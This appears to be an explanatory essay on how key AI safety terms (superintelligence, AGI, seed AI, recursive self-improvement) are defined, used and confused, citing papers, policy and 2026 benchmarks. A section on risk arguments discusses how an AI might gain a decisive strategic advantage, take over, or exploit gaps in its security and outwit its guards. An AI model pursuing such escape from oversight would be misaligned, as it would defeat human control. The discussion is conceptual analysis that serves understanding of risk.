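# Shared and precise definitions of AI safety terms, for specialists and laypeople

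## What is the complaint about AI safety vocabulary?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It is full of sentences that two people can both accept without noticing that they mean different things. For example, both may agree that "superintelligence is near", but one may mean that a machine far cleverer than any human is a few years away, while the other may mean that the kind of AI already on phones will soon be used in offices.

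In September 2026, President Donald Trump signed an order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence". Later that year Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that superintelligence was coming soon. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) explains that the word typically refers to a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities. So the government now calls products already on sale by the same word Wang uses for something that has yet to arrive.

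The complaint is that many of the field's main terms lack shared, precise definitions, and that the resulting confusion does some harm. Four terms cause a good deal of the confusion. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual tasks, though people dispute the threshold. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. Seed AI is an initial AI designed to improve itself repeatedly until it is far more capable than when it began. Neuromorphic AI is AI modeled on the brain, which may refer to its chips, its algorithms or a partial copy of a brain, depending on the writer.

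### Ambiguity, vagueness and drift

Words can be imprecise in different ways, which need different remedies. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026), a paper on how chatbots settle the meaning of disputed words, distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous term has two or more distinct meanings, while a vague term has one meaning with no sharp boundary. For example, everyone knows what "tall" means, but there is no exact height at which a person becomes tall.

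The term "alignment" is ambiguous. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that it can refer to alignment with a specific user or with the values of society at large. For example, a model that helps a burglar plan a break-in is aligned with its user but not with society.

"Frontier AI" is vague. Gekker and colleagues use it for the most capable general-purpose systems "at or near the leading edge of current development", and most people in the field would accept something like that. But "near" has no clear cutoff. A model six months behind the best one is a borderline case, which competent users of the term would classify differently.

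A speaker can resolve ambiguity by saying which meaning they intended, but they can't remove vagueness that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which nobody can make literally mean "anyone under eighteen" just by intending it. A person can still draw a line at eighteen for some purpose, but that is a choice, and others will judge it by how simple and useful it is and how little it disturbs ordinary usage. Similarly, a legislator who defines a frontier model by a number is choosing a line, not discovering one.

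Many words are both ambiguous and vague. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of "harmful", which could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even after someone specifies emotional harm, there are still borderline cases. "AGI" is probably both ambiguous and vague too.

Drift is a change in a word's meaning as new groups adopt it. "Superintelligence" is a current example. It was a specialist's word for a hypothetical machine, but the President now prefers it as a name for existing technology, on the grounds that "it's not artificial, it's super". In *AI by any other name?*, a lawyer's commentary on the order, Dickey notes that existing legal definitions have not changed for now, so an agency may write "SI" about systems that the law still treats as AI. Drift also tends to create ambiguity, because earlier users rarely give up the old sense.

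### What a definition can do

Asking people to "define their terms" doesn't settle much by itself, because they could give different kinds of definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) separates descriptive definitions, which report how people use a word, from stipulative ones, which assign a meaning regardless of earlier use. A stipulative definition can't be wrong about usage as a descriptive one can, but it can be unhelpful, and other people can ignore it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described an approach between the two, called explication, which keeps the central uses of a word and stipulates the rest for a particular purpose. Most people who call for shared AI terms seem to want an explication.

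*Definitions, Dictionaries, and Meanings* (Swartz, 1997) lists seven kinds of definition, including the operational definition, which states the test or measurement that decides whether a term applies. An example from medicine is to count a person as obese if their body mass index, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, exceeds 30. Anyone with scales and a tape measure can apply this definition, but it ignores the ratio of fat to muscle, so it can give an answer that a doctor would reject.

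AGI has been defined in all of these ways. Someone who says that "AGI" usually means broad, human-level AI is reporting usage. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, stipulates in its charter that AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". And according to Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI*, a leaked agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft included a test of whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. An accountant could apply that test, but a narrow product that sold extremely well might pass it, and a system that matched humans at everything would fail it if its makers gave the system away.

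*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes 2025 work by Hendrycks and colleagues, who split general intelligence into ten domains, such as reasoning, memory and perception, and adapted psychological tests to score AI on them. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent, with serious gaps in long-term memory. A profit test and a psychological test can both be precise and still give different results for the same AI system.

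People also argue without noticing that they are using different kinds of definition. One person might say "that isn't what AGI means", which is a claim about usage, and another might answer "it's what we mean by it here", which is a stipulation. These remarks don't contradict each other, so the argument can go on for a long time.

### How the words got out

An important term can start casually, as "AGI" did. Around 2002, the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing about AI with broad, human-level abilities and beyond. Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that "Real AI" seemed too controversial. Philosophers already used "Strong AI" for a thesis about whether machines that behave as if they have minds really have them. Shane Legg, a former colleague, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The book came out in 2005, and Goertzel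 learned only later that Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in a 1997 article on future technology and its risks.

Goertzel didn't love the term and finds fault with all three of its words. No real system is totally general, for instance, and nobody has a totally clear idea of what intelligence is. Legg and a co-author once collected more than 70 definitions of it. Goertzel calls terminology boring but concedes that in practice "it makes a lot more difference than it 'should'".

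At that stage the readers were mostly specialists. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* traces how the ideas of a fairly small community spread through web forums, career advice, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions. The community had roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and in worry about human extinction. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* adds that researchers worried about extinction built their own intellectual world outside the universities. Terms could become standard there without journal referees questioning what they meant.

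Members of the community then took these terms with them as they dispersed into technology companies, academia and policy organisations, a move described by Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre. OpenAI wrote AGI into its charter. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, has talked about AGI while saying he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of it. Governments adopted newer terms as well. The Institute for Law & AI's *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* recounts that the European Union built part of its AI Act around "general-purpose AI", and Britain built its 2023 AI Safety Summit around "frontier AI". By the end of 2026, Giella was treating superintelligence as the latest tech buzzword, heard from chief executives and the Oval Office.

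### Who is asking for shared terms

Lawyers, safety engineers and forecasters want clearer AI safety terms for somewhat different reasons. Lawyers care because the term used in a statute determines what the statute covers, and the Institute for Law & AI's review counts 101 definitions for 69 terms for advanced AI alone. Safety engineers object to how AI researchers use the word "safety". *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that these researchers borrow engineering methods but use the word in senses those methods were never meant for. Forecasters care because, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, much of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will arrive comes from differing definitions.

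The most organised request for shared definitions is in the AI security agenda by Gekker and colleagues, who come from the security company Irregular, the research institute RAND and several other organisations. AI security here means the overlap of AI and cybersecurity, including the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. One of the agenda's 18 priority areas is to "clarify language through a standard taxonomy". Gekker and colleagues argue that funders, researchers and policymakers who lack common terms may work in isolation and miss chances to cooperate, and that unclear terms could make public discussion worse. They propose a glossary that is kept up to date, workshops between research communities, surveys of how people use the words, a review of the terms in AI laws, guides for journalists and policymakers, and tests of whether new definitions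 help people understand.

How did a taxonomy get onto a list with nation-state theft? The researchers began with five interviews, out of 30 invitations, and drew up about 60 candidate projects. Fourteen experts from industry, government and civil society then met in a workshop, added ideas and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. The researchers converted those ratings to a much steeper scale, on which the five marks became −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and averaged them. Seven more experts estimated how much effort each project would take, and two researchers counted the efforts already under way. The final score was:

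cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+1" stands for the new project, which would share the available benefit equally with the existing ones.

The taxonomy scored 0.51 for cost-effectiveness, which ranks ninth. The experts gave it an importance score of 15.20, about a third of the 46.89 they gave the top item, a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI. But the other half of the formula makes that strategy roughly nine times as costly. The taxonomy ranks ninth because its estimated cost was low relative to its possible benefit. The exercise did not measure how much harm bad terminology does.

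The rank is also fragile. The taxonomy came tenth by raw score, and it moves up a place because the published list leaves out a higher-scoring item on auditing AI companies, which appears in the importance list instead. The steep scale is a bigger concern. The published average and spread fit a set of ten ratings: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. If the person who gave the 5 had given a 4, the average importance would have fallen to 6.2 and the cost-effectiveness to about 0.21, putting the taxonomy well outside the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their scale may amplify extreme ratings and that their panels were small.

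The item the experts rated was also limited to "AI security" and its relation to trustworthiness, control and alignment. It did not cover "superintelligence" or "seed AI", so applying the ratings to those terms requires a further argument.

### The claim to test

The case for shared definitions needs three things to be true, and any of them could fail.

For the complaint to be serious, loose terms must do harm, not merely annoy people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the dispute that followed when a research team announced in 2023 that it had seen "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model. Critics and supporters largely agreed about what the model did but fought over whether it counted as AGI. That looks like a verbal dispute, which would disappear if both sides said what they meant by "AGI". But wasted argument is a fairly small harm. The case would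 be stronger with an example of someone misjudging a risk, or passing a defective law, because of a loose term.

Shared definitions also have to reduce that harm, and they won't if nobody adopts them or if the dispute wasn't about the word. Gekker and colleagues themselves warn that some differences in terminology reflect real conceptual disagreements, and that standardising too early can suppress useful variety.

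One set of definitions also has to serve both specialists and laypeople. The agenda suggests layered definitions, with one version for a general audience and another for researchers. These count as a single set only if both versions refer to the same things.

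## What does superintelligence mean?

The idea of superintelligence was around long before the word became popular. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an "ultraintelligent" machine could design a better machine than people could, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early, but many people who worry about such machines today want to stop anyone from building one.

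In Good's definition, "any man however clever" means a machine must surpass the best human in each activity, and "all" allows no exceptions. Later writers changed nearly every part of this definition, and their changes affect which machines count as superintelligent.

### Bostrom's definition, phrase by phrase

The usual reference today is Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which defines superintelligence on page 22 as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". AI Impacts' *Glossary of AI Risk Terminology and common AI terms* takes its entry from that page. By then Bostrom had been adjusting the wording for years. Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, wrote of an intellect much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, a short essay for the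 website Edge, again used the best human brains as the standard, but required the machine to beat them in every significant cognitive domain. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019) quotes another version, about outperforming "the best current human minds" across "many very general cognitive domains", and notes that Bostrom concedes it is vague.

Bostrom does not specify how much "greatly" is. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses "AI" for machine intelligence of human level or above, "AI+" for anything more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence. AI++ is, say, at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. But no common scale measures the intelligence of both mice and humans. Chalmers also considers a fixed multiple, such as a hundred times human intelligence, but the multiple depends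 on the scale used. Scores of 1,000 and 10 differ by a factor of a hundred, but on a base-10 logarithmic scale they become 3 and 1, which differ by a factor of three.

The *Takeoff Forecast* from AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, defines artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a system that is "much better than the best human at every cognitive task". It places a "superintelligent AI researcher" one step below ASI. Such a system is vastly better than the best human at AI research but may not be at other things. The forecast estimates that humans working alone, and improving only the software, would need 95 years to get from that step to ASI, with an 80 percent confidence interval from 2.4 years to a million years. The interval's width mostly reflects ignorance about how hard the work is, but it also means that the estimate can't be used to determine where "much better" begins.

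Some tasks leave no room for "much better" at all. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Superintelligent*, gives the example of tic-tac-toe, which a careful human already plays perfectly. Read literally, the AI 2027 definition would therefore disqualify every possible machine. Yudkowsky gets round this by rating performance separately in each domain:

- Subhuman: worse than most humans.
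- Par-human: about as good as most humans, better in some places and worse in others.
- Weakly superhuman: better than all humans most of the time, and than most humans all of the time.
- Strongly superhuman: better than all humans by a significant margin.
- Optimal: impossible to improve on.

In every cognitive domain, a superintelligence on this account is either strongly superhuman or optimal. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast that replaced the AI 2027 models, uses "virtually all cognitive tasks" where those models used "every". This wording also avoids the tic-tac-toe problem, but it allows unspecified exceptions, as Bostrom's definition does.

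"Humans" could mean a typical person, the best expert in each field, or humanity working together. Bostrom's famous sentence alone doesn't make clear which he intends, and a machine that outperforms a typical person would be a much smaller advance than one that outperforms everybody at once. His other wordings point to the best expert. He has a separate term, "strong superintelligence", for a level vastly above the combined intellectual abilities of all humanity, as quoted by the philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*. A group of experts can be far more capable than a single expert. Bostrom remarked in the 1998 paper that it took about 400 engineers to produce a new computer chip. A machine could be a better engineer than any one of them and still do worse than the whole team.

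The phrase "virtually all" also allows exceptions. The 1998 paper names scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields that count. The 2014 sentence names none, and "of interest" leaves open whose interest matters. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that nobody can list and weigh the domains without making arbitrary choices. It is unclear, for example, whether to count picking out objects in a cluttered room or responding to emotional cues, both of which take a lot of processing. One researcher might also treat mathematics as one domain and another might treat it as forty, and a machine that excels at mathematics would look much closer to "virtually all" on the second list.

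Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain superhuman at some things and poor at others, and they would abandon the scale from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence. Their objection applies more to some definitions than to others. A definition that requires a machine to beat the best human in every domain doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because such a machine is ahead however the domains are weighted. The weights matter once a definition allows exceptions. If a machine beats humans in 95 domains out of 100, the other five might be skills such as perfumery and writing limericks, or they might include long-term planning and persuasion, and most people would want to know which before deciding how worried to be.

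### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom also divides superintelligence by how a system surpasses humans. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose joint performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many very general domains. A quality superintelligence is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter", roughly as humans are smarter than other animals.

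These forms suit different kinds of work. *Superintelligence 5*, an online reading group's notes on this part of the book, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times faster would find it in a tenth of the time, but ten people searching side by side would find it only a bit sooner than one. Extra minds help most when a task splits into parts they can do in parallel, though they have to spend some effort communicating. One participant doubted that numbers help much even in science and the arts. There may be a thousand times as many trained composers now as in the 18th century, he wrote, but there aren't a thousand Mozarts. Others replied that earlier generations had already made the easier discoveries.

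Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others, so in the long run all three could do the same things. That may be right, but they would become equal only after further inventions, and we have to judge an existing system by what it can do now.

Chalmers assumes that speed and intelligence are independent, so a system that only runs faster is no more intelligent than before. If a perfect copy of an ordinary person's mind ran a million times faster than the original, Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence, but on Chalmers's terms it wouldn't even reach AI+. The dispute is verbal, since the two could agree about everything the copy can do, but a reader comparing their predictions about "superintelligence" could easily miss that.

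In 1998 Bostrom did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences, arguing that they are not intellects and do many things worse than one person does. For instance, you can't have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". The 2014 book allows groups to qualify, but existing companies presumably still don't, because a collective superintelligence has to far outperform the cognitive systems we already have.

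### The Statement on Superintelligence and the companies

The word reached a much larger audience in October 2025, when Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported on an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from technology. The letter, *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". It has 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition.

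The sentence that people signed doesn't define superintelligence. A paragraph of context above it refers to systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks", which is close to Bostrom's definition. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), has "most cognitive tasks" and omits "significantly". Bloomberg used "vastly more capable than humans" and didn't mention tasks. The ban would cover a machine that narrowly beat everyone at 60 percent of cognitive tasks under the press release's wording, but not under the wording on the Statement's own page.

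The signatories quoted in the press release had varied ideas about what they opposed. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" produce a power that we could neither understand nor control. Neither Good nor Bostrom includes uncontrollability in the definition, and if it were included, the Statement's first condition could never be met and its temporary ban would be permanent. Joseph Gordon-Levitt, another actor, said that big technology companies use "superintelligence" to mean AI that imitates humans, grooms children and makes money from advertising, which is a complaint about existing products.

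The Future of Life Institute warns that many of the leading AI companies openly aim to build superintelligence within about ten years. These companies use the word in different senses. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders wrote about systems dramatically more capable than even AGI, which fits the older usage. Mark Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025 promised "personal superintelligence", an assistant that helps each person pursue their own goals. His phrase describes whom the system serves more than how capable it is. In November 2025, Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that stays under human control and often works on particular problems, such as medical diagnosis. A system that outperformed every doctor but could do nothing else would be a "medical superintelligence" in this sense, but, like a chess program, it would be too narrow to meet Bostrom's definition.

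### Three systems, three definitions

Differences in wording matter more if they change which actual machines count as superintelligent. The table applies three of the definitions to three systems. We assume that each copy in the last system can do any mental task a typical educated adult can, runs at a hundred times human speed, and can message the other copies freely.

| System | Good | Bostrom (2014) | AI 2027 |
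|---|---|---|---|
| A chess engine | No | No | No |
| The strongest models of late 2026 | No | Probably not | No |
| A thousand fast copies of a human-level system | Unclear | Yes, as a speed superintelligence | No |

The chess engine clearly falls short of Bostrom's definition. It beats every human by a wide margin, which satisfies "greatly" and "humans" on any reading, but it does so in only one domain. Wikipedia has used a chess program, Fritz, as its example of a system that doesn't meet the definition.

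The late-2026 models are harder to classify because they are general and, in some areas, far ahead of humans. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes a five-page paper that Anthropic posted on December 2, signed by its model Claude. The paper settles the decades-old question of, roughly, whether every well-behaved linear transformation of a certain infinite-dimensional space keeps some smaller part of that space within itself. It proves that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. A formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

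Models do much worse at judging research. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (August 2026) had models choose the better of two AI safety proposals and compared their choices with those of experts. The best model agreed with the experts on 60 percent of 92 pairs, where guessing would get 50 percent. They estimated that humans would get 77 percent. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

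The two results come from different systems, since an internal Anthropic model found the proof and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got the below-chance score. TASTE measures agreement with experts, and a judge wiser than the experts would sometimes disagree with them. But such a judge would be unlikely to score as low as a coin flip unless the experts' choices were close to worthless. So the models don't meet Good's definition or AI 2027's, because one clear weakness rules out "all" and "every".

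Bostrom's definition covers "virtually all" domains, not all of them, so one weakness isn't enough to show that the models fall short. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give further examples: AI systems in early 2026 still struggled to interpret everyday scenes reliably or to perform feats of manual dexterity. "Probably not" is therefore a fair answer to whether the models are superintelligent by this definition. But someone who excluded vision and dexterity from the domains, and considered research judgment a minor one, could argue that they are without getting any fact about the models wrong.

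Whether the thousand copies count as a superintelligence depends on the definition. At a hundred times human speed, they would do 100,000 years' worth of one person's thinking every year. Good's definition seems to require a single machine, but Good (1962) had already considered cooperating machines and said that if they communicated tightly enough, it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one or several. It is less clear that the copies would surpass "any man however clever". They would certainly produce more than the cleverest person, but there may be theorems that an ordinary mind wouldn't find in a hundred thousand years, in which case the copies would fail at some of the activities Good had in mind.

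Under Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence, even a single copy of a human-level system running a hundred times faster than a person would qualify, if a hundredfold counts as "much faster". But his general definition requires a superintelligence to greatly outperform the best human minds, and an ordinary mind may not do that at chess or mathematics even with plenty of time. A system can therefore be a speed superintelligence and arguably still not meet the general definition.

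The thousand copies are not superintelligent under AI 2027's definition, because a typical copy is faster than the best human but not much better in any other way. The scenario has a lower milestone for speed and numbers, the "superhuman AI researcher", which is two steps below ASI. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of definitions from 1965 onwards, quotes the scenario's definition of this milestone as an AI that matches the best human in the field but works faster and costs little enough to run in large numbers. A company that built the thousand copies could therefore announce superintelligence, citing Bostrom, and a critic could deny it, citing AI 2027, even if they agreed about everything the machines could do.

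### Which risk arguments need the strong sense

Writers on AI risk often say "superintelligence" when a weaker condition would be enough. Yudkowsky argues that many or most alignment problems should appear before full superintelligence, so assuming superintelligence is usually sufficient to produce a problem but rarely necessary. He recommends naming the specific property that causes the problem.

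The intelligence explosion is one case where a weaker condition is enough. Good's version starts from a machine that is better than us at everything, but the argument uses only its skill at designing machines. Chalmers restates the argument without any notion of general intelligence. His version needs only one ability such that a system with more of it can build systems with still more of it. Programming might be such an ability. If other abilities we care about increase along with programming, they will grow explosively too. Chalmers finds this link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy.

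Dangerous misuse requires even less capability. A model that is far better than any human at breaking into computers or designing pathogens is dangerous in the wrong hands, even if it is bad at unrelated tasks. People who make this argument don't need the word "superintelligence", and using it invites the reply that superintelligence is a long way off.

The argument about AI takeover requires the most demanding reading of "humans" but allows a looser reading of "virtually all domains". The argument is that one system could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which AI Impacts describes as enough superiority for an agent to control most of the universe's resources by itself. To do this, the system would have to beat humanity's combined efforts to stop it, not just the best individual. It would need to be good at strategy, technology and probably persuasion, but not at unrelated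 skills such as judging wine. A thousand fast copies might also pose a greater takeover risk than a single genius, although they wouldn't count as superintelligent under AI 2027's definition.

Complete economic obsolescence, one of the fears that the Statement lists, depends more on how many tasks machines can do than on how far they outperform people. Machines that were only slightly better than people, and cheaper, could take over most paid work if they could do nearly everything. They would meet the "virtually all" condition but not the "greatly" condition.

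The argument that no human precaution can be relied on does need the strong sense. Yudkowsky holds that if a person can think of a plan that serves a superintelligence's goals better than the one we expect it to follow, we should doubt that it will follow the expected plan, because it would have thought of the better plan too, or of an even better one. So we couldn't count on it to overlook a gap in the security around it or to misjudge its guards. This follows only if the machine is at least as good as us in every domain relevant to the plan. A system that could prove new theorems but was poor at judging people might well make a mistake that its guards could notice.

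## What is seed AI, and is it the same as recursive self-improvement?

A "seed AI" is a machine that could start an intelligence explosion by improving itself. It might begin much weaker than the machine Good imagined. Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement helps to produce the next.

Seed AI is not the same as recursive self-improvement, because a seed AI is a kind of system and recursive self-improvement is a process. A seed AI that nobody has switched on hasn't started recursive self-improvement. A company with dozens of models and thousands of staff could go through recursive self-improvement without building a seed AI.

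### Yudkowsky's seed

Yudkowsky (1999) said in a mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, that he had invented the term "seed AI". He meant an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. It would redesign itself to be more intelligent, use that intelligence to redesign itself again, and continue until it reached the limits of its hardware or became intelligent enough to create nanotechnology. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) took a single seed AI becoming superintelligent as the default scenario, and advised designers to plan for this to take weeks or hours.

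*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes a seed AI as designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Self-understanding is the demanding part. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do, can alter code without representing what the code is for. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that could understand how a piece of its own code contributes to its intelligence and invent something better.

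If we take the routine that searches the AI's memory as an example, the loop would go roughly like this:

1. Programmers build a system with enough general intelligence to understand small parts of its own code.
2. They give it the search routine to improve, along with a clear measure of success, such as how fast the routine finds things.
3. The AI writes a better routine. It is now partly the cause of one of its own components.
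4. The programmers, or the AI itself, make the AI more intelligent in some other way. It goes back to the search routine and finds an improvement that it couldn't see before.
5. The better routine makes the AI a little more intelligent again, which may or may not be enough for it to find a third improvement.

Whether the loop continues depends on step 5. If the gain is too small, the loop stops until the programmers step in. Yudkowsky compared the process to a line of dominoes, where the fall of the first one matters less than whether it knocks over the next. He admitted he had no idea how intelligent an AI would have to be for the whole line to fall.

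Knowledge makes it easier to acquire more knowledge, so human culture has grown faster and faster, but the brains doing the learning have stayed about the same. Yudkowsky calls this weak self-improvement. A seed AI would be strongly self-improving because it would improve the intelligence it uses to make improvements. He therefore thought human culture was a poor guide to how fast a seed AI would progress.

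Yudkowsky expected human programmers to do nearly all the useful work in the early stages, and he warned that recursive self-improvement was "not a cheap way to achieve AI". Yudkowsky (2002), in *Re: AI:This is how we do it*, guessed that 80 percent of the effort of building a seed AI would go into general intelligence, 10 percent into self-improvement and 10 percent into making the AI "Friendly", meaning roughly that it behaves well towards people. He was probably describing the machine he wanted to build, not defining the term. If being Friendly were part of the definition, a hostile machine that improved itself wouldn't be a seed AI, and the term would be useless for describing the danger. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, said that many of his opinions had changed since 2002.

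### Getting better at getting better

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) distinguishes three things that people often confuse. In self-modification, a program changes itself, but not necessarily for the better. In self-improvement, the changes make the program better, but not necessarily better at making improvements. In recursive self-improvement, the program also gets better at making improvements.

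Self-modification is the least impressive of the three. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code to hide from antivirus software, but the new version does the same job as the old one. Self-improvement makes a system perform better. A genetic algorithm, for example, generates many candidate solutions, keeps the best and varies them, so its answers improve. But its search method stays much the same, and the gains soon shrink. Recursive self-improvement requires a system that "gets better at getting better", with each version better than the last at producing the next one. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working example.

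Repetition alone doesn't make a process recursive in this sense. Yampolskiy imagines taking a program that speeds up other programs and running it on its own code. The first pass might make it 20 percent faster and the second 3 percent, for a total of about 24 percent (1.2 × 1.03). After a few more, further passes would gain nothing. If every pass instead made the program 20 percent faster, ten passes would make it more than six times as fast.

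Yampolskiy goes further and says that a true RSI system would, in theory, escape diminishing returns, with its improvements growing over time. That seems too strict for a definition. An AI that made itself a hundred times better at research and then levelled off would not count as RSI, yet it could still be extremely dangerous. Whether the loop has started is a separate question from how far it will go, and the second is easier to debate if its answer isn't built into the definition.

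His distinction between buying better hardware and engineering it is more useful. Almost any system performs better with more memory or a faster processor, but buying them doesn't make it better at improving itself. To count, the system would have to engineer a faster type of memory.

AI can also improve other AI without forming a loop of self-improvement. *Import AI 468* (Clark, 2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, discusses PostTrainBench, a test that gives an AI agent ten hours on a single chip to improve a model whose weights anyone can download. Locus, a system from the startup Intology, scored 44.7 percent, against a human baseline of 51.1 percent. Locus is doing real AI research, but the models it improves don't take over from it and run the next round, so the test measures one step of the loop.

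### How the "self" got bigger

The definition of "seed AI" has narrowed over time. LessWrong's *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on a web forum where many of these ideas spread, once defined it as an AGI that would serve as the starting point for a recursively self-improving one. Editors changed this to an AGI that improves itself by rewriting its own source code. Alignment Forum's *Seed AI* adds "without human intervention", which would exclude the early stages Yudkowsky described, when programmers do most of the work. An editor has flagged the LessWrong entry as needing an update because it still described the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's old employer, as trying to build a seed AI.

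The term probably faded because AI developed differently from how Yudkowsky pictured it. He imagined a program that reads and edits its own source code. Today's leading models come from training, which sets billions of numbers that nobody writes by hand. When such a model helps improve AI, it mostly writes training code and runs experiments for a successor rather than rewriting itself.

The term "recursive self-improvement" has stayed in use because people interpret "self" broadly. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes the process as a chain in which one AI creates a second, which creates a third, so "self" refers to a family of systems. Yampolskiy had earlier asked what "self" refers to if each generation replaces most of the code. He suggested keeping the initials RSI but reading them as "Recursive Source-code Improvement".

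The meaning of RSI has continued to broaden since then. Clark now uses the term for a speedup in the work of AI companies, so the "self" includes thousands of employees. In *Import AI 482*, Clark writes that a benchmark for tuning software to run on Huawei's chips will help China "do its own form of RSI", which makes the "self" a country rather than a program that understands its own code.

### Definitions from 2025 and 2026

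Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay that Clark and Marina Favaro published on June 4, 2026, did much to popularize the term RSI. It uses the term for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and adds that "we are not there yet". By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the essay says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

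People were still choosing the goals, and the essay gave mixed evidence on whether AI could do this instead. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken a detour, and asked models to suggest a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how each session turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 64 percent of the time. But in 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 percent of the time.

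Four days after the essay appeared, Clark (2026) described two versions of RSI in *Import AI 460*. In the "maximalist" version, an AI is smart enough to design its own successor autonomously. Clark gave this a 60 percent chance of happening by the end of 2028. The "prosaic" version is a compounding speedup in the productivity of AI labs, and Clark wrote that the evidence, while not conclusive, supported the idea that it had started at Anthropic. So in the same week he told readers that RSI was not here yet and that a form of it probably was. These statements are consistent, but someone who read only one of the two pieces could easily be misled.

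An even weaker sense had appeared in May, when Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI "contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself", and described that as recursive self-improvement. One good coding assistant would fit this description, even if the improvements didn't compound.

In a 2025 paper on how big a software-driven intelligence explosion could be, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden quantify a related threshold, which they call ASARA ("AI Systems for AI R&D Automation"). AI meets it if a company could replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human. For a company with 1,000 researchers, that means 30,000 systems doing 900,000 researcher-years of thinking every year. The definition specifies the amount of labor but not how much faster AI would improve, because the systems would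 still have to share the company's chips to run their experiments. Applying it also requires deciding what "equally capable" means.

Ajeya Cotra's *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, asks what would happen to AI research if all the people disappeared. It has three thresholds:

- **Adequacy**: AI could make at least some progress by itself, however slowly.
- **Parity**: Losing the AI would slow progress more than losing the people.
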